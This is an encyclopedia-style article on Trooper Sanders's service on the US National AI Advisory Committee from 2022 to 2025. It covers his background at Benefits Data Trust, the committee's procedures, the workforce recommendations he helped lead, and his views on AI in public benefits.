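# Trooper Sanders on the US National AI Advisory Committee

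## Sanders's background and how the committee worked

Trooper Sanders is an American policy adviser and nonprofit executive who served on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts that advises the US President and the White House on artificial intelligence (AI). The Commerce Department named him one of the committee's 27 founding members in April 2022. He chaired the committee's working group on the workforce in its first year and later co-chaired its successor. When he was appointed, he ran Benefits Data Trust, a nonprofit that helped people claim public benefits such as food assistance and health coverage.

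### Career

Sanders came to AI from social policy. He advised Al and Tipper Gore during the Clinton administration and Michelle Obama during the Obama administration, according to *Meet Trooper Sanders, Benefits Data Trust’s new CEO* (2019), an interview on the Philadelphia news site Generocity. His White House work ranged from military family policy to mental health, according to his official biography in NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023). He holds a master's degree in regulation from the London School of Economics and a master of laws from the University of London.

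Sanders came to focus on AI during a fellowship at the Rockefeller Foundation, a large US philanthropy, where he developed strategies for dealing with the technology's effects on social and economic equity. He left to become chief executive of Benefits Data Trust, starting on 16 September 2019. Shortly before he started, he told Generocity that technology and data had "enormous potential to serve people better and more efficiently."

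Many people who qualify for a benefit never apply for it. Benefits Data Trust used data from state agencies to find households that probably qualified for a program but had not enrolled. In Louisiana, for example, it matched data for the state health department to find likely candidates for WIC, the federal nutrition program for women, infants and children. It then contacted people by text message or phone, and its staff checked callers' eligibility for several programs at once and filed the applications. In *Meeting the Challenge*, its report on 2022, the organization said it secured 100,000 new enrollments and $255 million in new assistance that year.

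For part of this work, the organization used software. With fellows from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, it built a machine-learning system to take in and clean the states' data. It also ran a chatbot called Wyatt that helped students through the federal application for college aid, and it planned to add predictive models and virtual assistants. Sanders therefore knew AI mainly from using it in social services, a subject on which he also published articles.

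He held other advisory posts on AI during these years. Benefits Data Trust's *Trooper Sanders*, a staff biography, lists an external advisory committee at Carnegie Mellon University's Block Center for Technology and Society and an American Bar Association task force on law and AI. According to a later biography, AAA-ICDR Foundation's *Trooper Sanders*, he has since founded Predawn.ai, an advisory practice on AI and society.

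### Mandate and membership

Congress created NAIAC through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defense authorization act. The provision, which appears in the U.S. Code as *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, requires the Secretary of Commerce to set up the committee. It also lists 13 subjects on which members advise the President and the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office that coordinates federal AI work. The subjects include American competitiveness, the state of the science (including progress toward artificial general intelligence), oversight of AI systems, and opportunities for rural and Tribal communities.

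Several of these topics were close to Sanders's experience. One was the use of AI to improve government operations, including health care. Another was the workforce, where Congress asked for advice on job displacement and on training for people who face barriers to employment, and specifically named low-income populations and people with disabilities.

Congress also wanted NAIAC to report to the President and ten congressional committees within a year of the act, and at least every three years after that. The first deadline passed before the committee had any members. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that administers NAIAC, had a charter ready in September 2021. The department had called for nominations a few days earlier, and it received 487 by the late-October deadline. Candidates then went through a security and conflict-of-interest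 review, disclosed their finances and certified that they were neither registered lobbyists nor foreign agents.

NIST's announcement of 14 April 2022, *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*, lists the 27 members and their employers. They included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, university professors, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and the head of the technology institute at the AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation. Membership fell to 26 in October 2022, when Zoë Baird of the Markle Foundation resigned to take a job at the Commerce Department.

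The department gave no reasons for its individual choices, so any explanation of Sanders's seat is an inference, though an easy one. The law called for members from nonprofits and civil society as well as from companies and universities, and his organization was the only one on the list whose main work was enrolling people in public benefits. He had also held the Rockefeller fellowship and had twice done policy work at the White House.

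Members served three-year terms without pay but could claim travel expenses. Under the charter in force when Sanders joined, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, they could serve two terms in a row and then had to sit out a year. NIST's renewed charter of September 2024, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* (2024), loosened the rules on term length by allowing one-year and two-year terms. It also caps membership at 35.

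The founding members served as special government employees, a status that brings unpaid outside experts under federal ethics law. Unless an exception or a waiver applied, members could not join the discussion or vote on a matter in which they, their spouse, their minor child or an organization they helped to run had a financial interest. For Sanders, the rule covered Benefits Data Trust, which worked with state governments and assisted ten federal agencies in 2022. Advice on how government should deliver benefits could conceivably have affected its finances.

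### From a draft to the President

NAIAC could not make rules or give orders to agencies. Under NIST's first charter, it was to function "solely as an advisory body." NIST estimated its running costs at about $300,000 a year in 2021, with the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff, and $750,000 a year in 2024, with the equivalent of two.

Advice normally began in a working group, a small team of members who gathered evidence and drafted text for the full committee. The committee had five working groups in its first year, and each member sat on two. The groups heard from federal agencies and outside experts before they wrote anything. The charter bars subgroups from advising the President, the Initiative Office, the Secretary of Commerce or NIST directly, and the full committee had to debate and adopt any recommendation before it could go to them.

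That debate took place in public. A NIST official approved the agenda, attended the meeting and could adjourn it. Members of the public could send written comments beforehand or speak briefly. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2024), a Federal Register notice for a meeting in autumn 2024, set aside about ten minutes for public comments and said speakers might get two minutes each. The committee met in public three times in its first year. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) describes public sessions nearly every month in the second year, when the committee also began to issue short documents between its annual reports. NAIAC's *FINAL Meeting Agenda* (2024) for 2 May 2024 scheduled just over two and a half hours for the working group chairs' updates and the debate on drafts combined.

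On 22 February 2024, for example, the committee considered four drafts from its subcommittee on law enforcement. Congress had required the subcommittee as a separate body, but its drafts, like any other text, needed approval by a vote of the full committee. One draft concerned the inventories in which federal agencies list their uses of AI. Agencies could leave out "sensitive law enforcement" uses, and the subcommittee wanted to narrow that exception and have claims to it reviewed. Reggie Townsend of the software company SAS asked whether more disclosure might hamper police work. Subcommittee members answered that the inventories contain very little detail. The two bodies then agreed to replace "external review" with "oversight" to make clear that government officials would do the reviewing.

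The chair, Miriam Vogel, called the vote, and staff polled the members by name. According to NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024), 16 approved the recommendation with edits, one recused herself and seven were absent. A quorum was a simple majority of the members without a conflict of interest, or exactly half if the number of members was even. Sanders voted to approve all four items with edits. Nobody voted against any of them. Two members recused themselves from one vote each: Ashley Llorens of Microsoft on a proposal about common commercial products, and Ayanna Howard of Ohio State University on the sensitive-uses proposal. The minutes give no reason for either recusal.

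NAIAC sent the formal reports required by Congress through the Secretary of Commerce to the President and Congress, who then decided what to do with them. NAIAC had proposed, for example, that agencies appoint chief AI officers, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required agencies to designate them. NAIAC listed this among its "adoptions to date," but the match does not show that the committee's advice was the cause, since the White House was hearing from many others on the same questions.

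The committee continued after the administration that had appointed its members left office. FedScoop, a news site on federal technology, reported that the committee voted for a draft list of ten priorities for the new administration on 28 January 2025, eight days into President Trump's second term. In July 2026, NIST was still taking nominations for members but had no meetings scheduled, according to its web page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*.

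### Whose views the documents carry

Most of what NAIAC published has no individual author. The members presented the Year 1 report as "the consensus of the full Committee," but added in the acknowledgements that it did not necessarily represent "the complete opinion of each individual Committee member" or of the members' employers. The report has an addendum for members' own perspectives. In one, which the research institute Data & Society republished as *Member Perspective*, some members welcomed many of the recommendations but objected to the overall approach. They had wanted the committee to base its work on a framework of rights, like the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

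A sentence in a NAIAC report is therefore weak evidence of what Sanders believed, even in his own working group's chapter. He chaired the group, so it is reasonable to think he found the text acceptable, but the published report does not show who wrote which passage or what he may have conceded to get it approved.

The minutes show little of what Sanders himself contributed, because they mostly attribute remarks to "members." The February 2024 minutes record his votes but not any edits he may have wanted. They attribute two points in the discussion to him by name. Townsend recalled his call for "a compelling vision" of AI's future, and when the committee considered how AI could improve research, Sanders asked it to include the social sciences.

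NIST's *Archived Information* (2025), a list of the committee's output, separates recommendations from "non-decisional documents" such as findings, statements and proceedings. NIST does not define that label there, and it can be misleading. It covers the Year 1 report, which contains 24 recommended actions, and the law enforcement subcommittee's roadmap, on which the full committee had held a recorded vote. A document labeled non-decisional may still have the committee's approval, and only the minutes can show whether it does.

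Members who mentioned their NAIAC membership in a personal statement had to add that the views were their own and did not represent those of the committee, NIST, the President or a list of federal departments. NIST added the US government as a whole to that list in 2024. Sanders's articles and interviews are therefore the best evidence of his own opinions, but he could not commit the committee to them, and if a later recommendation resembles one of his articles, that does not prove it came from him. Members also spoke for themselves when they discussed the committee's own work. At a public event in April 2023, on the day NAIAC released the draft of its first report, the moderator introduced the members on the panel as speaking "as experts not for the NAIAC," according to a transcript published by the Washington think tank Brookings (2023).

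## The workforce group and the Year 1 report, 2022 to 2023

In NAIAC's first year, Sanders chaired the working group named Supporting the U.S. Workforce and Providing Opportunity and was a member of another, U.S. Leadership and Competitiveness. Miriam Vogel, the committee's chair, announced the groups and their leaders at the first meeting on 4 May 2022, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

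Sanders was one of nine members of the workforce group. The others were Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, Sayan Chakraborty of the software company Workday, Susan Gonzales of the nonprofit AIandYou, Haniyeh Mahmoudian of DataRobot, Christina Montgomery of IBM, Fred Oswald of Rice University, the law professor Frank Pasquale and Reggie Townsend of SAS. The group's task was to explore how to prepare current and future workers for AI in every sector, and how to develop a diverse workforce with opportunity in all regions.

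The competitiveness group studied how the National AI Initiative Office operated and how the federal government should organize its AI work. Gonzales and Townsend also belonged to both groups. Sanders was not a member of the group for Leadership in Trustworthy AI, which studied how to assess and govern AI systems.

### Public meetings

The first meeting was mostly speeches by officials. The second, at Stanford University on 12 and 13 October 2022, had five panels of outside experts. Vogel later said at the Brookings Institution that each working group had invited experts on the areas it planned to cover, so Sanders's group probably chose the workforce panel.

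The panel's three speakers were Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers; Karen Levy, a Cornell University scholar who wrote a book on the electronic surveillance of truck drivers; and Daniel Chasen of the HR Policy Association, an employers' group. According to the HR Policy Association's *National AI Advisory Committee Hearing on the Implications of AI* (2022), Chasen described companies that used AI to suggest training to employees, make workplaces more accessible to marginalized workers, and find talented people with unusual educations or careers. The association also reported that the panelists agreed such tools could harm workers without proper oversight. In its own short summary, NAIAC said the panel had discussed side effects of AI in nursing and education and stressed that leaders should include workers' voices when they adopt technology.

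These accounts contain nothing from Sanders. NAIAC's summary covers the guests and their topics, and MeriTalk's article on the first meeting quotes Vogel and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, complained that as of 13 October 2022 NAIAC had not posted its meeting records, although federal law required it to.

CAIDP also objected to a contract that NIST had announced in July 2022. According to the terms CAIDP reproduced, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization, would attend working group meetings and draft NAIAC's reports for the members to review and approve. CAIDP wanted the members to write their own report. NAIAC stated that its five working groups had developed the content, but if the contractor drafted the report, the wording is even harder to trace to Sanders or any other member.

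Members began to discuss proposals for the report at their third meeting, on 10 February 2023 at the SAS Institute in North Carolina, and considered a full draft in Washington on 25 April. MeriTalk counted 13 objectives and 23 actions in that draft, one fewer of each than in the final version. The draft already included all six workforce actions.

### Labor market data

The first action the committee wanted was for the Department of Labor to modernize the federal Workforce and Labor Market Information system, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics develops with state offices. The system relies on surveys and gives a good picture of the national economy, but it often cannot show what is happening in a particular region now. That matters because displaced workers usually look for jobs near home.

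The committee connected this gap to a change in hiring. Some companies and state governments had begun to hire people for their skills, with or without a degree. NAIAC thought this would help workers who were unlikely to go back to school, and would open jobs to underrepresented candidates. Hiring this way works only if people know which skills employers want. With current local data, AI tools could find patterns in job openings and skills. A warehouse worker who had lost her job to automation could then see which of her skills local employers needed and what she might learn next.

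To get there, the committee asked the department to do several things:

- collect data in real time, with enough detail for state, regional and local conclusions;
- publish an indicator of AI's probable effects on jobs and of the skills worth learning;
- study gig workers, including their health and the new opportunities open to them;
- add experts on AI and the workforce to its advisory group on the future of workers.

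The administration had requested $673.4 million for the Bureau of Labor Statistics for fiscal 2023, compared with $587 million the year before. NAIAC asked for "robust support" in later years, with more money for the states' computer systems, but did not name a sum.

More detailed data also carries a greater privacy risk, since a person is easier to identify in a small area or an unusual occupation. The committee proposed applying the rule that binds the Census Bureau, so the department could use the information only for statistics and could publish nothing that identified a person or a business. Under that rule, the government could publish better information for displaced workers, but it could not use the data to find them and offer help. Benefits Data Trust, by contrast, matched individual records to find households and then called them.

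Two members of Sanders's group talked about this work at Brookings the day after the April meeting. Townsend called it a "necessary first step" that would help government and industry see which skills people had and which they would need. Gonzales said the public debate focused on schoolchildren and doctoral students and left out people already at work. She described a teacher who kept getting offers of AI tools from companies, although nobody had explained to her what AI was.

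### Training and hiring for government

The other five actions dealt with the federal government's own need for AI talent. One agency had told congressional auditors in 2021 that it had more than 2,000 vacancies requiring digital skills. Government pay was too low to compete with private companies, and hiring and security clearances took too long. Small programs such as the US Digital Service, which brings technologists into government, could not meet the demand.

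The committee first asked for an overall plan to educate new civil servants, train current ones, and bring in experts for short periods. The next three actions covered these parts in more detail.

The main proposal for new civil servants was a United States Digital Service Academy, an accredited university modeled on the military academies. Its first class would have about 500 students, who would work for the government for five years in return for their education. The idea came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier federal panel. Its executive director had been Bajraktari, the chair of Sanders's other working group. The commission had recommended a technical curriculum, and NAIAC added public administration and "sociotechnical" subjects, which cover a technology together with the people and institutions that use it.

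Because one academy would produce few graduates, the committee also suggested a Digital Service Academic Compact with existing colleges, which was meant to produce several times as many. Students at those colleges would take AI-related degrees on similar terms. Like the academy's graduates, they would owe five years of service, but they could work for a participating state, local or tribal government.

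For current employees, the committee proposed formal AI career fields, incentives to take courses and degrees, and a basic introduction to AI like Finland's free online course, Elements of AI. Congress had already told the federal Office of Personnel Management to create an AI job category by July 2022, and the committee noted that the agency had missed the deadline. The committee also wanted posts for AI ethicists and other specialists in areas such as civil rights, workplace safety and health equity.

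The committee's most concrete argument about equity was that training current federal staff in AI would bring more people of color into a field that had trouble with diversity, and that some of those trained would later take their skills elsewhere in the economy. It reported that people of color made up nearly 40 percent of the federal workforce, but held 33 percent of senior-level positions and 23 percent of career posts in the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the civil service. The committee wanted the administration to include AI opportunities in the goals of President Biden's 2021 order on diversity in the federal workforce. It set no numerical targets and did not explain how AI training would correct the imbalance in senior posts.

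For short-term help, NAIAC recommended strengthening the existing technology programs and suggested a civilian National Reserve Digital Corps, another idea from the national security commission. Corps members would work for agencies as advisers, instructors or developers for up to 38 days a year. They would be special government employees, as Sanders and his colleagues were on NAIAC.

The last action was immigration reform. People born abroad made up more than half of the US AI workforce and about 66 percent of US AI graduates, according to Georgetown University research that the committee cited. Many could not stay because the government awarded H-1B work visas by lottery and capped them at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with graduate degrees. Under country quotas, Indian applicants for permanent residence could wait decades. NAIAC urged lower barriers but did not propose changing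 the cap or the quotas.

The chapter was therefore narrower than the group's assignment. Only the labor data proposal addressed workers in general, and none of the six actions gave employees or unions a say in how employers used AI, although the October panel had stressed this.

### AI leadership in the White House

Several other proposals match the assignment of Sanders's second group, which was to study the AI Initiative Office and the coordination of federal AI work. He may have helped shape them, but NAIAC did not attribute them to a group. It placed them under the theme of trustworthy AI, so the group on that subject may have drafted them. The footnotes suggest the influence of other people in the competitiveness group. They cite the national security commission and the Special Competitive Studies Project, both of which Bajraktari had led, and a study co-written by Daniel Ho of Stanford,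 who sat on both groups.

The committee first addressed two vacancies. The AI Initiative Office had had no director since August 2022, and Biden had not appointed a US chief technology officer. For most of its existence, the office had worked with the equivalent of three full-time employees on loan from other parts of government. The committee asked for at least six permanent employees with expertise in AI governance and in coordinating agencies.

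It also proposed a Chief Responsible AI Officer for the whole government, based in either the Initiative Office or the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending and management. The officer would make sure agencies applied the principles of trustworthy AI, produce a common strategy, consult communities affected by AI systems, and decide whether more agencies needed their own AI chief.

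An Emerging Technology Council would work at a higher level. Several White House offices, including the National Security Council and the National Economic Council, each handled part of technology policy, and the committee saw duplication and gaps between them. The council would bring the heads of these offices together with cabinet secretaries, possibly under the Vice President. It would give equal weight to civil rights and equity, the economy, and national security. NAIAC said it could serve temporarily until the Initiative Office was stronger, or work alongside it permanently.

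The members wrote that the right arrangement depended on relationships inside the White House, and offered these bodies as both alternatives and complements.

### The four members' statement

Committee members Janet Haven of Data & Society, Liz O'Sullivan, Ballantyne and Pasquale thought the report lacked a foundation in rights and published a joint statement in its addendum. Ballantyne and Pasquale belonged to Sanders's workforce group.

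They were pleased that the report cited the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but called this "insufficient." They wanted the United States to put civil and human rights ahead of "corporate concerns," and they called on Congress to legislate, starting with data privacy. They also proposed public-interest audits and impact assessments, with ways for people to get redress.

Two of their complaints related directly to Sanders's work. They said the committee needed to consider protections for workers, especially those in low-wage and insecure jobs, as employers increasingly used algorithms to hire, fire, monitor and manage them. They also asked it to investigate AI in areas where vulnerable groups had the most at stake, including public benefits, health care access, housing, education and care work. In the report, NAIAC had mentioned "more equitable benefits provision" as something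 AI might offer agencies, but it made no recommendation on the subject.

The report also addressed rights. Its introduction listed core beliefs that closely follow the Blueprint: AI systems should be safe and effective, people need protection from algorithmic discrimination, privacy is paramount, and people should know when a machine is making a decision and have recourse such as human intervention. One action concerned enforcing civil rights law. The Justice Department's program on civil rights and AI listed a single attorney, and NAIAC backed a request for at least $4.45 million to expand it. The committee also suggested that the department consider whether it needed more power to demand documents from companies, because victims of a discriminatory algorithm often cannot see how it works.

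The two sides therefore agreed on many principles but disagreed about where to begin. In their opening letter, Vogel and vice chair James Manyika wrote that governance must start by weighing an AI system's risks and benefits in a particular use. The four members wanted to start with people's rights. Suppose an algorithm wrongly denies food assistance to a small share of applicants. An agency that weighs risks and benefits might accept those errors if the system helps many more people. If the agency starts from rights, each applicant is entitled to an explanation and a remedy, however well the system performs on average.

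Sanders's workforce group was divided. In her statement, Montgomery described IBM's support for risk-based regulation, and Chakraborty called for "balanced frameworks" that would leave room for innovation. Ten of the committee's 26 members contributed to the addendum, including five from the workforce group. Sanders did not contribute, but that does not show which side he favored.

The dissenters got some of what they wanted. When NIST announced on 22 June 2023 that the report had gone to the President, it also published a new list of working groups, including one called Rights-Respecting AI, according to its *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*. That October the committee issued a recommendation on applying NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in a way that respected rights. The recommendation appears in NAIAC's *National AI Advisory Committee* (2025),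 an archived copy of its web page.

### What the government adopted

Some of the proposals resemble later policy. The committee, which NIST administers, published a list of eight recommendations that it said President Biden's October 2023 AI order had put into effect. They include chief AI officers in the agencies, a White House AI Council, easier immigration for AI experts, and recruiting and training AI talent for government.

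The evidence is clearest for the hiring measures. By late January 2024, the Office of Personnel Management had given agencies more flexible ways to hire AI specialists, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). The US Digital Service and the Presidential Innovation Fellows, two of the programs NAIAC had wanted to strengthen, were hiring more people for AI projects.

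Other matches are looser. The AI Council coordinated policy across agencies, as the proposed technology council would have done, but it dealt only with AI. On immigration, a president can change procedures, but Congress sets the visa caps. NAIAC was also not the first to suggest such measures. The national security commission had published its proposals on federal AI talent in 2021, and members of Congress had already introduced plans for a coordinating body. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

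The committee's list does not include the Digital Service Academy, the academic compact, the reserve corps, a Chief Responsible AI Officer for the whole government, or labor market data. The Department of Labor had begun to modernize its data before NAIAC reported, so later progress there would be weak evidence of the committee's influence.

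## Workforce recommendations and the end of his term, 2023 to 2025

NAIAC reorganized its working groups in mid-2023, soon after it finished the Year 1 report. It planned nine groups to replace the original five, according to NIST. One of them, AI in Work and the Workforce, took over the subject of the group Sanders had chaired. The members met on 19 July to discuss the groups' priorities, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee July Updates* (2023).

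By April 2024 the committee again had five groups. According to NAIAC's Year-Two Insights Report, Sanders and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO chaired the workforce group, whose only other members were Fred Oswald and Reggie Townsend. All four had belonged to the first year's nine-member group. Of the other five, Sayan Chakraborty and Frank Pasquale had left the committee in early 2024, and the other three were in other groups.

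Sanders and Ballantyne were co-chairs by April 2024, but their start date is uncertain. NIST's 2023 list names no chairs, so they may have led the group from the start or taken over later. Ballantyne had been one of the four dissenters in the Year 1 report.

### Second Chance Skills and Opportunity Moonshot

In October 2023, NAIAC recommended a "moonshot" (a large, ambitious federal program) for adults who need another chance to gain skills and find good work. NAIAC's summary of the recommendation does not limit the program to people with criminal records, although "second chance" often refers to them in American policy.

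The committee based the idea on two developments. First, there was evidence that generative AI improves average performers' work in professional tasks such as writing, and may even close the gap between them and the best performers. Second, more employers were hiring for skills, and workers could earn short credentials that add up to a larger qualification. For example, an office assistant who writes passably might use a chatbot to produce better reports, and an employer who judged her by a work sample instead of requiring a degree might then offer her a better job.

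This evidence supports only part of the proposal. It concerns people who already do professional tasks reasonably well, and it does not show that AI would help someone who reads poorly or has been out of work for years. It also does not show how AI would affect pay. If AI makes an average writer nearly as good as an excellent one, employers may hire more average writers, or they may pay less for the skill.

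The summary does not name the studies behind the claim. It also gives no lead agency, budget or target, and does not describe what the program would offer, such as courses, grants or job placements. The full recommendation may be more specific.

### National Campaign on Lifelong AI Career Success

NAIAC's second recommendation, *National Campaign on Lifelong AI Career Success* (November 2023), dealt with people who look for work or change careers later in life. The committee argued that these workers had trouble finding good jobs even when employers were short of staff. People tend to see older workers as less able to learn new skills. Older workers also make up a disproportionate share of the long-term unemployed and of those who want a job but have given up looking, according to a 2022 Economic Policy Institute study that the committee cited.

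The committee drew particular attention to three groups:

- veterans, who often struggle to find well-paid civilian jobs and see their earnings drop sharply when they leave the military;
- military spouses, who have difficulty building careers, keeping up professional certifications and earning as much as people outside military families;
- caregivers, including parents and adults with aging parents, who face obstacles at work and when they return after a long period of full-time care.

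For these points, it cited research and articles from the RAND Corporation, the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, the Rosalynn Carter Institute for Caregivers and *Harvard Business Review*.

NAIAC wanted the administration to run a national campaign to counter false beliefs about whether older people can succeed in high-tech jobs and to promote their value to the economy. The government would contact older workers directly, offering help in moving to new work and examples of successful AI careers. It would also obtain "measurable commitments" from employers on hiring, mentoring, training and working conditions. The campaign would build on the Department of Labor's Workforce Hubs and on Joining Forces, a White House program for military families.

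The committee did not name a lead agency, set a budget or timetable, or suggest how to measure the employers' commitments. It also did not define "later in life." A soldier may leave the military at 22 and a parent may return to work at 35, so the proposal in effect covered several kinds of people with interrupted careers.

The connection to AI was also thin. The footnotes all cite work on the general difficulties of older workers, veterans, military spouses and caregivers. In its later summary, NAIAC added that the growth of AI would create further challenges for these groups, but it did not identify any. The campaign relied mostly on persuasion, and the committee did not propose stricter enforcement of age discrimination law.

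NAIAC did not credit either recommendation to a working group. Sanders's group is the obvious candidate, but in 2023 the committee also had groups on the economy and on education and inclusion. NAIAC did name the source of some other work, such as the proposal for a national AI literacy campaign, which its February 2024 minutes credit to the education group. The attention to military families fits Sanders's earlier White House work, but that alone does not show that he wrote or suggested the text.

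### Just transitions for workers

According to NAIAC, the working group chairs reported on their plans at the public meeting on 22 February 2024, and the workforce group expected its work to cover four subjects. These were a new way to measure what workers produce in an economy that uses AI, a new model for education after high school, worker protections and their enforcement, and a "just transition" to AI-assisted work.

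Unions first used the term "just transition" to argue that workers in polluting industries should not bear the burden of environmental policy alone. Applied to AI, the term meant that the government should do more for workers than teach them to use the new tools.

NAIAC expanded on the idea in its Year-Two report that May. The group wanted to go beyond "today's narrow reliance on reskilling" as the answer to lost jobs. Retraining has limits because a laid-off worker needs a job to train for and enough money to live on during the course. The group therefore planned to study how people could build skills while still employed and move more easily to better jobs, along with policies to give them the money and time to prepare.

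The group also wanted the new statistics to measure economic well-being, quality of life and mobility, so that they could show where output and livelihoods were diverging. Gross domestic product measures output, which can grow while some workers become worse off. If a call center uses AI to handle the same number of calls with half the staff, its output per worker doubles, but that figure doesn't show what happened to the people it dismissed.

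The May report left worker protections, the third subject on the February list, out of the group's plan. It instead included worker rights in the plans of the Safety, Trust, and Rights group, to which neither Ballantyne nor Sanders belonged.

The committee also held several public sessions on workers. Seven union representatives had already briefed it in June 2023. On 16 April 2024 it heard from Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, Justin Brown of the Oklahoma Department of Human Services, and Michael Ellison of CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computer science. Sanders was one of six members at a session with the public on 10 July, according to NAIAC's *Listening Session Minutes* (2024).

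The workforce group then organized a 90-minute briefing for 1 August called AI and Just Transitions for American Workers. In its notice, NIST said the panel would look for "worker-first approaches" that help people succeed throughout their careers. NIST invited employers, workers and experts to contribute, and said dignified jobs with room for advancement were also good for the country's competitiveness.

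A second panel with the same title took place on 4 September 2024. NAIAC's *Draft Agenda* (2024) names Sanders and Ballantyne as moderators and as co-chairs of the group, and sets aside 85 minutes for the discussion. The four speakers were:

- Gil Alterovitz, the senior AI official at the Department of Veterans Affairs;
- Darnell Epps, founder and chief executive of Thurgood Industries;
- Nicole Smith, chief economist at Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce and a co-author of its report *The Future of Good Jobs*;
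- John Soroushian of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank.

The draft agenda is the only written account of the panel available online, and it contains no questions or remarks. The committee's website linked to NIST's video archive for a recording, and in January 2025 the committee was still promising a summary of the meeting. It issued proceedings on just transitions in October 2024, but NIST lists them as "unavailable online" and tells readers to request a copy by email. It is therefore unknown what Sanders asked the speakers or what he thought of their answers.

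Those proceedings are also the only workforce document from 2024 in NIST's archive, which covers the committee's output up to 21 January 2025. The archive has no recommendation on any of the four subjects the group had planned to address.

### The report for the Trump administration

In January 2025, NAIAC prepared a report for President Trump with proposals in ten areas, the first of which was the workforce. The draft cited executive orders from Trump's first term to support its priorities, and its workforce section used the phrase "smooth transitions between jobs" instead of "just transitions."

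The first workforce proposal was that federal, state and local governments coordinate their policies on AI and work. The administration would raise the subject in its regular dealings with governors, mayors, state legislators and other officials, and would announce a national summit on "AI and American prosperity" within its first year. Employers, unions, nonprofits, researchers and frontline workers would also attend. The committee argued that AI's effects would depend on local economic conditions and that states were already writing their own AI laws.

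The second proposal was for people who had lost their jobs to AI or were likely to. NAIAC wanted federal agencies to develop a joint strategy that combined job training with public assistance. Someone who loses a job may need food, health care and housing before training can help much. The committee said existing training was often too narrow and assistance programs were too hard to use, and that both problems could delay a return to work. It asked for simpler administration and help with applications and eligibility, and suggested that AI could make the service faster.

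Helping people with applications and eligibility was also the main business of Benefits Data Trust, so this is the workforce proposal closest to Sanders's own experience. He defended it publicly, though that does not show that he wrote it. In FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025), which calls him the committee's workforce chair, he argued that "every bit of friction and inconvenience and frustration" could delay people's preparation for the changes ahead, and that streamlining would help both individuals and economic growth.

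The draft did not estimate the cost of the strategy or name an agency to lead it. It also did not explain how officials would determine whether AI had caused a job loss, which would matter if the extra help were only for workers displaced by AI. For example, an employer that buys AI software during a slump may have two reasons for a layoff. Elsewhere in the report, the committee suggested a "GI Bill" for AI skills, named after the 1944 law that paid for veterans' education, but did not specify who would qualify or what it would pay for.

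FedScoop and MeriTalk reported the committee's approval of the draft on 28 January 2025, but neither listed the members' individual votes. Sanders probably voted for the report, since FedScoop quoted him supporting the workforce proposals.

### After Sanders's term

Sanders's term ran from April 2022 to April 2025, according to NAIAC's January 2025 member list. The list described him as the founder of Wise Whisper and no longer as head of Benefits Data Trust. There is no public sign that the Commerce Department gave him a second term.

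The terms of all the other founding members still on the committee ended the same month. That left four people on the list, whom the department had appointed in September 2024 for terms ending in September 2027: Beth Cobert, a former acting director of the Office of Personnel Management; Angie Cooper of Heartland Forward; Christopher Howard of Arizona State University; and Aneesh Chopra of the health data company Arcadia.

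The committee's current membership is unclear. NIST's web page, last updated in July 2026, tells readers to email for the member list. The page also says members may be asked for advice on subjects in America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy.

NAIAC still exists officially, but it has no meetings scheduled and shows little sign of activity. The administration has terminated or suspended more than 100 other federal advisory committees, according to NPR's *Trump cuts target federal advisory boards* (2026). Congress could change NAIAC's role when it renews the National AI Initiative Act. A House subcommittee held a hearing on 14 January 2026 partly to prepare for that, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026).

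There is no clear evidence that any government adopted the workforce proposals of 2023 or 2025. In its Year-Two report, NAIAC noted that the White House had carried out its recommendation for an AI safety institute, but did not say the same about the moonshot or the career campaign.

The Trump administration's AI plan partly overlaps with the 2025 proposals. According to Goodwill's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan*, it calls for agencies to convene employers and other groups to define the skills needed to build AI infrastructure, and to work with state and local governments. This is narrower than the summit NAIAC proposed, and there is no sign that the committee's report influenced it. Goodwill also noted that the president's fiscal 2026 budget request would cut the Department of Labor's funding by nearly 35 percent, end some employment and training programs, and merge others into a single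 grant to the states.

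## Equity, public benefits and government use of AI

Most of Sanders's public statements on AI are about its use in social services. He made them mainly as chief executive of Benefits Data Trust while he was also a NAIAC member, and they express his own views, not the committee's.

### Sanders's argument

In November 2022, Sanders gave the keynote at a data science summit held by the Social Policy Institute at Washington University in St. Louis. In the excerpt published as Benefits Data Trust's *Artificial Intelligence for Social Impact*, his main example of useful automation was software that took in and cleaned the states' data, which freed four employees for other work and let the organization help more people.

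In the same speech he warned nonprofits that their good intentions could lead them to take ethical shortcuts, and told them to ask what harm they might do. He was also concerned that some people are missing from the data. Large language models learn from written text, so they may learn little about communities that pass on more of their knowledge by speaking. He gave the example of African American men, who may say less to a doctor they don't trust. He wanted project teams to have as many social workers and sociologists as data scientists.

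His fullest statement is *Humans Must Control Human-Serving AI*, a Tech Policy Press article dated 7 August 2023, which he also wrote as chief executive. He addressed it to the leaders of agencies that provide food, health care and other help. These agencies were short of staff and relied on old systems, and Sanders thought AI could help them work more efficiently and treat people with more dignity. But he saw risks of discrimination, loss of privacy and worse working conditions.

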